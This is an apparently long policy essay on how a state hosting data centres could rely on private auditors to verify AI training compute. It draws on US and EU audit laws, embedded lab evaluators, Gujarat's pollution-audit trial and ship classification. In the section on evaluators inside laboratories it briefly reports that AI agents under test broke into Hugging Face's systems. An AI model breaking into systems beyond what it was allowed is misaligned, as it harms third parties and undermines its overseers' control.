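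Amendments of 24 August 2026 weakened the bill by removing a proposed standards commission and the instruction to write minimum safety standards. BSA, a trade association of software companies, welcomed the changes. California will therefore judge the quality of auditors but will not specify what developers must do to be safe.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone must register before selling or conducting an audit of a company's AI controls for compliance with California law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct by registered auditors. Auditors give their reports to the companies they audit.

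The conflict-of-interest rules became weaker as the bill progressed. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. It also keeps a broader ban on relationships that would impair an auditor's independence, but someone has to decide case by case what that ban covers.

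The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier draft of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. That would cover supervising auditors but not the audits themselves. A small host state could save most of that money by accepting auditors that California had already vetted.

Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that sets up a pilot program for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs, which will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Because the pilot covers finished AI systems,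 the state would learn little from it about who is training new ones.

### Europe and the federal bills

The European Union relies on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, a model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. The developer must also document the compute it used.

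Under the code, signatories have independent outside evaluators test these models in addition to their own staff. They can skip this if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, fails to find a qualified evaluator. If the search fails, they must allow for the added uncertainty when judging whether the risks are acceptable. Developers choose the evaluators, and nobody accredits them. The evaluators' reports go to the Commission's AI Office with the developer's own report, as far as confidentiality allows. The exception for failed searches is realistic because there are few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to search hard.

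The AI Act itself lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. This is a stronger tool because a public authority chooses the evaluator and decides what to ask. A host state outside Europe could copy this power more easily than it could build an AI office.

Two US federal proposals would make audits compulsory and license auditors. Kalkar and colleagues describe a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would license most independent verification organisations (IVOs). These IVOs would audit frontier models twice a year and would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The draft would also override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require assessments every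 six months by IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department.

| Measure | Who approves auditors | Is an audit compulsory? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Compliance with safety rules, including the developer's own framework |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency | No | Risks of AI systems; controls for complying with state law |
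| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | No | AI systems, judged by state risk standards |
| European code of practice | Nobody | For signatories, with exceptions | Tests of models with systemic risk |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Mainly the federal testing center | Yes, twice a year | Catastrophic risks of models |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Commerce Department | Yes, twice a year | Whether developers reduce catastrophic risks |

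None of these measures is mainly about independently checking training compute. An auditor could still come across compute records while examining something else, but a treaty monitor would want the auditor to look for them.

### What an auditor can be sure of

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) makes a much more demanding proposal. An auditor would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with the relevant standards. It would examine the whole company, including models used only internally, because a model can cause harm before its release. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits.

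The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company provides, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At level 2, auditors need more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the company.

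At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. This is the level that matters for finding a secret training run, since a developer that hides one is deceiving its auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. A state that relied on private auditors today would have little protection against a dishonest developer, though it could learn whether an honest one was careful.

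Level 2 might still be useful for monitoring compute. The information auditors should receive under the proposal includes compute allocation, meaning how a company divides its chips among projects. An auditor could compare these records with a cloud provider's bills. Suppose the provider billed for 20,000 H100 chips over 200 days, and the developer's declared projects account for 12,000 of them. At the 35 percent utilisation used earlier, the other 8,000 chips could have performed about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly half of the Illinois threshold as California defines it. The developer would have to explain the gap, which may have an innocent cause such as idle machines. The auditor would need the provider's bills as well as the developer's records to make this comparison, and the provider could not make it alone because it doesn't have the project records.

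Brundage and colleagues also propose rules against conflicts of interest. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People would have to observe a waiting period when moving between the industry and auditing. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The proposal also recommends urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

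Each audit finding would state the assumptions behind it and lapse when they no longer held, for example because the developer had changed the model. This is sensible, but a foreign government with a year-old report would have to find out whether the findings still applied.

### Separating payment from choice

The payment problem is central to the November 2026 paper by Kalkar and colleagues. They compare AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Many risky securities received top ratings. Evidence from pollution control, covered in the next section, also suggests that auditors favour those who pay them.

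Under their design, the companies would still pay, but into a compulsory pooled fund. One body would decide which IVOs are qualified and inspect their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, choose an IVO for each assessment and pay it. The administrator would not see the findings.

Each IVO that wants the job first writes a pre-evaluation plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods it will use and the evidence it needs. A committee rules out IVOs without the necessary skills or security, then compares costs among the rest. If several qualify, it can rotate the work among them. The company can object to an IVO because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but can't propose a replacement.

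The IVO receives its fee in stages, for instance after collecting the data and after delivering the final assessment. It earns no more for a favourable result. It also earns no more for finding additional failures, since a bonus for each problem would give it a reason to invent some.

If the company refuses access to some evidence, an arbitration authority settles the dispute. The IVO can report that the evidence was insufficient to reach a conclusion, which discourages a company from withholding evidence to get a pass. The full report goes to the company and the supervising body, and to the relevant regulator or court if the company must correct something. The public receives a statement of the result and its limits.

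Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating assessments, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block that spending. The supervising body would also inspect some assessments chosen at random, some with high stakes, and some that had drawn credible complaints. California's law doesn't require checks like these.

Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that most of the necessary bodies don't exist yet. Some of them are affiliated with AI evaluation organisations that might compete for the work. The design is also a heavy burden for a small state. If only two developers train large models on its territory, they would finance the whole fund, and either would gain considerable influence over the size of the budget by threatening to leave.

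They also disagree with the emphasis on frontier models and catastrophic risks in current American laws, and would extend evaluations to everyday uses of AI, such as in schools and hiring. This may be right for domestic policy, but a host state that has to report on training runs would want its few available auditors to focus on the largest developers.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

While legislators debated audits, developers began arranging their own. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. At the end of that month, large AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes external audits. The promises prompted a dispute over who would control the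 results.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that trade secrets could reach rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that it let evaluators it had previously worked with decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it removed confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text.

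The evidence for a safety finding can include a trade secret. If an evaluator reports that a training method teaches a model to conceal its mistakes, the developer may fairly object that the description reveals the method. At present, the contract usually favors the developer in disputes over how much to publish.

Anthropic named Faculty, a British AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

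On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary considerably. According to Apollo's account, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

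That is a reasonable compromise for a voluntary arrangement, but other terms restrict the assessors more. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to, and Transluce may work only with the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will help OpenAI's own researchers improve their models, which is closer to consulting than to auditing.

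thezvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is roughly what Illinois will require from 2028. And an evaluator whose access covers one training run cannot say whether there are others.

Voluntary access has nevertheless produced unwelcome findings. Anthropic gave confidential material to METR, a nonprofit evaluator that was assessing the company's argument that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

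Employees' willingness to talk to evaluators also matters. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Either way, colleagues who heard the story will probably be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

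Very few people are qualified to audit AI developers. CNBC describes the evaluators as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. Kalkar and colleagues add that the qualified pool overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors, who share professional networks and similar ideas about which risks are serious. METR, Transluce and Goodfire are based in California, and Apollo and Faculty are based in London.

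Apollo's assessment takes 24 person-months. If every audit took as much work, auditing ten developers once a year would occupy 20 people full time, and the six-monthly audits in the federal bills would occupy 40. Audits would be less thorough if demand grew faster than the supply of auditors. Two METR staff and another researcher had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than human researchers'.

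### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious use of private firms in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, but could choose which. The regulators would compete by finding cheaper and better methods of supervision, and governments would oversee them.

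This division of labour might suit a host state with few experts. Its parliament can ban training models above a threshold without permission, and licensed regulators can work out how to read power meters and usage logs. The state would then need enough expertise to judge the regulators, but not to do their job.

Hadfield and Clark recognise that AI companies might capture private regulators, as they might public ones. One answer is that several regulators are harder to capture than one. If a single public agency becomes too sympathetic to the industry, the whole industry escapes proper supervision. With five private regulators, a government can compare their results and withdraw the licence of one that consistently finds fewer problems, and the companies it regulated can move to the other four.

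However, a company needs to capture only one of the five. Suppose each regulator has a 20 percent chance of being lenient enough to overlook a serious problem. If the government assigns the regulator at random, the company has a 20 percent chance of getting a lenient one. If the company can sound out all five first, the chance that at least one is lenient is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Adding regulators would make matters worse unless the government detected the lenient ones quickly. Competition therefore works better if someone other than the company chooses the regulator, as Kalkar and colleagues propose for IVOs.

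To detect lenient private regulators, a government has to measure outcomes. It can compare regulators of food safety by counting the people who fall ill. But undeclared training runs are rare and their operators conceal them, so a regulator that reported none in five years might be excellent or useless. The host state would need a few checks of its own to find out, such as comparing chip deliveries with declared clusters. The history of ship certification suggests that withdrawing a licence is also harder in practice than in theory.

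### The auditor's home government

A good auditor can be useless to a foreign state if the auditor's own government won't let it share its work. For more than a decade, the accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges were in this position.

A 2002 US law gave the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board the power to inspect every firm that audits a company listed in the United States, including foreign firms. Inspectors read the audit's working papers, which record what the auditor examined and why it was satisfied. China's government refused to allow this, arguing that the papers could contain state secrets and that foreign regulators had no right to collect evidence on its territory without its consent.

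The accounting firms caught in between were mostly Chinese affiliates of the big international networks, and had registered with the American board. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, brought a case against them for refusing to hand over papers. A judge decided in 2014 that they should be barred from auditing American-listed companies for six months. They appealed, and four settled in 2015 by paying $500,000 each. Meanwhile, American investors kept relying on audits that American officials could not inspect.

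China dropped its refusal to allow inspections only when its companies risked losing their American listings. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would delist Chinese companies if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not inspect their auditors for three consecutive years, which put well over a hundred companies at risk. The two countries signed an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn the board's inspectors examined working papers in Hong Kong. In December the board announced that it had received complete access for the first time. In its inspection reports, published in May 2023, the board found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined at KPMG's Chinese affiliate and PwC's Hong Kong affiliate.

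The American board had therefore missed poor audits for years, even though the auditors belonged to famous firms. It knew which papers it wanted and had a right to them under American law, but it could not see them while the auditors' own government forbade it.

A host state would face the same obstacle with American AI auditors and would have less bargaining power, because it cannot threaten to exclude a developer from the world's largest stock market. It can refuse permission for a data centre, which may matter to a company short of land and electricity, but the company could build elsewhere.

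### Using a foreign audit

From 2028, a Malaysian ministry should be able to read the published version of an Illinois audit, like anyone else. The full report would stay with the developer unless the country hosting the data centre found another way to get it. The simplest way would be to license data centres on the condition that any tenant above a certain size hands over its latest full audit. Developers would probably accept this only from a country with good computer security.

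An audit report published under the Illinois law could arrive too late to help the ministry stop a training run. If a developer trained a model in Johor from January to April 2029 and its annual audit ended in November, it would have until December to publish, about eight months after the run finished. The report could still help the ministry decide whether to trust the developer next time.

The content of these audits would also only partly suit the monitoring of AI training. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company follows safety rules, not whether it trained another model in Malaysia. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each finding to the conditions of the assessment and not let it transfer automatically to another jurisdiction. A Chinese developer that trains in Johor and does no business in Illinois has no reason to commission an Illinois audit.

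The accreditation could be more useful to a host state than the reports. The state could hire a firm from California's list of designated IVOs, once there is one, to answer the state's own questions, including how many chips a tenant used and for how long. An assessment the size of Apollo's would cost about $600,000 if each person cost $25,000 a month, though that rate may be too low for such scarce specialists. A levy on large data centres could cover this without letting any of them choose the auditor. The state would also own the report, and the contract could give it the right to see the working papers.

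Malaysia would still be relying on California's judgment of who is competent. The IVOs' annual reports to California would help, since they cover methods and funding sources, but IVOs may redact them to protect US national security. A firm on California's list might also be unable to tell its Malaysian client about work for the American military. Malaysia could reduce this risk by hiring an auditor headquartered in a third country for American tenants, though most such auditors are now in London, and Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners.

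Chinese tenants present the opposite problem, because they or their government may refuse to admit an auditor from California or London, as China did with the accounting board. A host state with both American and Chinese developers in its data centres would need an auditor acceptable to both. Singapore might be a plausible home for such a firm, since it has large audit and legal industries and does business with both countries, but the firm would have to recruit from the same small pool as other AI auditors.

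## Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat pollution experiment

Under the Illinois law and the developers' own voluntary schemes, an AI company chooses its auditor and usually pays it. The best evidence on how this affects audit reports comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories and kept the old system at others.

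### The old system

The High Court of Gujarat set up the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board needed help because it was responsible for about 20,000 plants.

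On paper, some of the safeguards were stricter than those in the American AI laws. Each audit team needed a new certificate from the board every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor that filed false reports, and a plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

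Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board's staff distrusted the reports and mostly reviewed them as a formality. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did nothing with them, but the court refused.

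### Four changes

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, for the audit years 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A common pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
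| Back-checks | None | 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

The fixed fee covered the cost of the work and left a small profit. For the back-checks, staff from engineering colleges visited the plant, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges could not audit plants of this type, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked.

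In the second year, the researchers paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges visited a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to check how accurate the ordinary reports were.

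### What the back-checks found

For particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases, the ordinary audit reports put 7 percent of readings above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 percent above it. Auditors placed 73 percent of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. The false readings therefore usually showed plants narrowly complying, which was less likely to attract the board's attention than very low readings.

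Across all pollutants, auditors reported violations in about 16 percent of readings, while back-checks found violations in 44 percent. Auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 percent of all readings. Under the new system, this fell to about 5 percent, a reduction of roughly 80 percent. Auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit, but far fewer than before.

The plants also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank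 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because nearly all the reductions came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an accurate report. The board threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where readings were up to one and a half times the limit.

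Between 26 and 36 percent of plants in each group filed no audit report in a given year, and the new system did not clearly change that. Back-checks can correct only the reports that plants file. A host state would have the same problem with a data centre that nobody had declared.

### Which change made the difference

The researchers tested the four changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the back-checks.

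The researchers have some evidence on individual parts of the new system. When auditors began to be paid a bonus for accuracy, the pollution they reported at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, after falling during the first year. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it at all these plants at once, so another change at the same time could explain the rise.

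Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at a plant under the old one. This rules out the explanation that the new system simply attracted better auditors.

Gujarat's regulator approved a reform along these lines in 2012 and put it into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. The common pool used money raised for the study, so the trial also can't show how well a compulsory levy would work. The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose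 for AI audits would depend on such a levy.

### When honesty pays

The auditor's choice can be written as a condition. If an honest report would lose the client, then honesty pays when

p × L > R

where p is the chance that someone catches a false report, L is what the auditor then loses, and R is the value of the client's repeat business.

Suppose an auditor in Gujarat earns a profit of 20,000 rupees a year from each plant. A new client can stay for two more years under the rotation rule, so R is 40,000 rupees. If the board catches a false report, the auditor loses its certificate and a year's profit from 15 plants, so L is 300,000 rupees. Without back-checks, the chance of being caught might be 2 percent. The expected loss is then 6,000 rupees, which is less than R, so the auditor gains by filing a false report. With back-checks on 20 percent of reports, the expected loss rises to 60,000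 rupees, which is more than R, so the auditor does better by reporting honestly.

This leaves out the cost of doing the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to a plant and taking proper samples costs about 26,000 rupees, which an auditor saves by inventing the readings. With that included, an honest report costs the auditor 66,000 rupees if the plant can choose someone else next year, and 26,000 if the state assigns auditors at random.

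| Who chooses the auditor | Back-checks | Cost of honesty (rupees) | Expected loss from a false report (rupees) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | None | 66,000 | 6,000 | A false report |
| The plant | 20 percent | 66,000 | 60,000 | A false report, narrowly |
| The state | None | 26,000 | 6,000 | A false report |
| The state | 20 percent | 26,000 | 60,000 | An honest report |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Duflo and colleagues regard the changes as complementary. Random assignment removes the reward for pleasing the client, but an auditor that nobody checks can still save money by skipping site visits. Back-checks alone leave the reward for pleasing the client in place.

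Random assignment also reduces the number of checks a state has to make. In this example, the chance of being caught has to exceed 22 percent if the plant chooses the auditor, but only about 9 percent if the state assigns one at random. For a state with few inspectors, drawing lots is much cheaper than making more than twice as many back-checks.

The same calculation is less encouraging for AI audits. An auditor in Gujarat could lose 15 clients for lying about one. If an AI auditor had only three clients, each bringing the same 20,000 rupees of profit, L would fall to 60,000 rupees. The chance of being caught would then have to exceed 43 percent to deter lying, even with random assignment. A host state would need to check nearly every other report or add a heavy fine.

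Back-checks make it more expensive to bribe an auditor, because the plant has to compensate the auditor for the risk of being caught. A small textile mill might find the bribe too expensive, but an AI developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could easily pay more than an auditor would earn in a decade. The individuals who sign the report should therefore probably face criminal penalties as well.

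### Competition for clients

More competition among auditors may not fix bad audits. Evidence from car testing suggests that clients are more likely to leave a strict auditor than a careless one.

In New York State, licensed private garages test whether cars meet emission limits. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The effect shrank with each additional competitor but continued up to the sixth.

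A driver didn't need to bribe anyone, because a garage that gave a pass could expect years of servicing and repair work in return. That expected business is the R in the condition above. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave were less likely to become lenient when competition increased. New garages were the most lenient, since they still had to build a customer base and, where the state fixed the price, couldn't attract drivers by charging less.

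The effect was also stronger for cars whose results were easier to manipulate. Older cars had a tailpipe test, which a mechanic could fake by testing a cleaner car instead. From 2004, New York tested cars of model year 1996 and later by reading their diagnostic computers, which made cheating harder.

Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so this evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial's. But Bennett and colleagues argue that differences between the cars are very unlikely to explain the pattern, and leniency rose only where neighbouring garages competed for the same customers.

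Audits of factories that supply international companies show a similar pattern. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined how well auditors check whether suppliers follow their buyers' codes of conduct. According to the researchers' summary of the study, which covers nearly 17,000 audits at almost 6,000 suppliers, auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid instead of the buyer, and when members of the audit team had visited the supplier before. Some of this could reflect real differences between factories. For example, suppliers that pay for their own audits might be better run.

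*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that auditors with more training in auditing found more violations, while those with higher academic qualifications did not find significantly more. A host state could therefore probably train engineers or accountants to do much of the routine checking without hiring AI researchers.

Competition is harmful when auditors compete for the favour of the companies they audit. In Gujarat, auditors competed for places in the new system, which had more applicants than it needed, and then for the accuracy bonus. A state can therefore license several auditors as long as it assigns them to companies. The private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose would face the same pressure as New York's garages if AI companies could choose among them. Nearly all AI auditors are new firms with few clients, like the garages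 that were most lenient.

Random assignment works less well with only a handful of auditors. The Gujarat trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, but a host state might find only two qualified AI auditors, and a developer could then predict its auditor fairly easily. AI auditors may also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would give the auditor more time to become friendly with the developer, so the state would have to rely more on back-checks.

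### What a state could back-check in a data centre

The Gujarat back-checks worked because an independent engineer could repeat the measurement with the same instruments and expect a similar result. Some of the figures a data centre reports can be remeasured in the same way, so a state with little AI expertise could check them.

Chip counts are the easiest to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes inspections in which the operator submits a list of serial numbers and a map of its racks, and the inspector compares a random sample of chips with the list. If an operator lists 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 500 elsewhere, an inspector who asks to see 100 chips chosen at random from the list has a 99.4 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip.

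That check would not reveal extra chips. To find those, the inspector has to choose machines at random and look up their serial numbers on the list. If a fifth of the chips in the building are undeclared, checking 20 machines would have an almost 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

Inspectors also have to check that the machines are real. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set out dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of company representatives, looking for tampered labels and testing whether the equipment works. Surprise visits would also help, because setting up dummy servers takes time.

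Billing records are also fairly easy to check. The state could ask large customers for the invoices they received and compare them with the provider's records. Its tax authority may already hold the accounts of both provider and customer, and its staff know how to find an invoice that appears in only one of them.

The state can compare the operator's electricity figures with the power company's. If the operator reports an average of 12 megawatts and the power company has billed it for 20, the operator has to explain the difference. But a correct electricity figure would not establish how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, conclude that power readings alone place only weak limits on undeclared computation.

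The number of operations is much harder to check. Baker and colleagues note that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside, even with physical measurements. Two honest figures may also differ, because developers often make chips repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared at 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵ on the hardware. A back-checker who found the higher figure couldn't distinguish this from cheating without understanding the training method.

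A host state could get around this by setting its reporting threshold in chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours billed. H100 chips running at full speed in the 16-bit format would need about 28 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. Some customers would have to report despite performing far fewer operations, but the state wouldn't have to determine how efficiently anyone's chips were running.

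| Reported figure | Independent check | Could a state with few experts do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Serial numbers, sellers' delivery records | Yes |
| Chip-hours billed | Customers' invoices, tax records | Yes, if there is an outside customer |
| Electricity used | The power company's meter | Yes |
| Operations performed | Re-running part of the work | No |
| Whether a job was training | Probes, classifiers, access to code | Not without specialists |
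| Results of a safety test | A second evaluator repeating the test | No |

In Gujarat, a plant's pollution was still comparable ten days after the audit, so a second reading could check the first. A state can likewise check chips and invoices months later, because chips usually stay in their racks and invoices remain on file. But the readings that might distinguish training from other work can be taken only while the job runs. To have a record that the operator can't change, the state would need its own sealed recorder in place before the run began.

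A host state could also copy Gujarat's use of engineering colleges. Electrical engineers from a public university could read meters and inspect serial numbers without knowing how to train a model, but their university shouldn't depend on the data centre's owner for research money. Repeating a safety test would still require one of the few specialist evaluators.

Accurate reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the board acted on them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of nearly one plant in ten. A host state that has spent years attracting a hyperscaler might hesitate to disconnect the company's data centre, even if the back-checks are reliable.

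## Ship safety certificates issued by private classification societies

If a government won't act on a bad report, other governments sometimes can, as in shipping. The state that registers a merchant ship, called its flag state, must make sure the ship is safe. Most flag states leave the inspections to classification societies, private bodies that write technical rules for hulls and engines and check whether ships meet them. When a ship reaches a foreign port, that port's inspectors can board it and keep it there until the owner has made repairs.

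### How the delegation works

The main treaties are the SOLAS convention on safety at sea and the MARPOL convention on pollution. According to *Recognized Organizations*, a guide by the International Maritime Organization (the United Nations agency for shipping), under both treaties officers of the flag state should survey its ships, but the state may entrust the work to organisations it recognises. A classification society entrusted with this work issues safety certificates in the state's name. It usually also "classes" the ship, certifying to the owner, insurers and customers that the ship meets the society's own rules.

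According to training slides from TRACECA, a transport programme linking Europe, the Caucasus and Asia, virtually all maritime administrations find it necessary to delegate some or all of this work. Small flag states could hardly manage without delegating. The Marshall Islands has about 40,000 inhabitants, but its ships trade all over the world and many never visit the country. To survey them itself, the government would need engineers in Rotterdam, Shanghai, Houston and dozens of other ports, where the large societies already have offices.

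Much of the world's shipping sails under such flags. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers inspections of foreign ships under an agreement among the maritime authorities of Canada and most European coastal states. From 2023 to 2025, ships registered in Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands accounted for 17,216 of the 49,762 inspections, more than a third. Certification is even more concentrated, with six of the 31 societies listed in the report accounting for about 87 percent of the entries.

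A flag state typically approves several societies, and the shipowner chooses and pays one of them. A strict society therefore risks losing the client, as a strict auditor did in Gujarat. Shipowners can also change flags, so a registry that earns fees from foreign owners has a reason not to be too demanding, much like a government trying to attract data centres.

### The guarantee

A flag state remains responsible for the inspections it delegates. Under SOLAS, as reprinted in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951), the state must in every case "fully guarantee the completeness and efficiency of the inspection and survey". Parliamentary papers from 1950 in the National Library of New Zealand contain an earlier version of the rule in almost the same words.

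Two codes set out what the guarantee involves. Under the III Code, which covers how states carry out the treaties, a flag state should run an oversight programme with adequate resources, be able to order extra surveys of its own, and employ people who know both its rules and those of the societies. The IMO audits its member states against this code. The RO Code, adopted in 2013, sets minimum standards for the societies, which it calls recognised organisations. According to Knowledge of Sea's *Recognized organization*, the RO Code's first two parts are mandatory, but the third, on how a state should oversee its societies, is only a recommendation.

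Making the rules optional here is a problem, since a state that delegates because it has no surveyors will also struggle to employ people who can judge the quality of a survey. A host state with no AI engineers would have the same trouble guaranteeing a cloud provider's work.

### The Erika

By 1999, the tanker Erika, built in Japan in 1975, had sailed under eight names and three flags, most recently Malta's. Four classification societies had certified it in turn. CPEM, the French commission of enquiry into accidents at sea, reported in its *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika* that it had traced the owner to a Maltese company controlled by two Liberian ones, but could not establish with certainty who was behind those.

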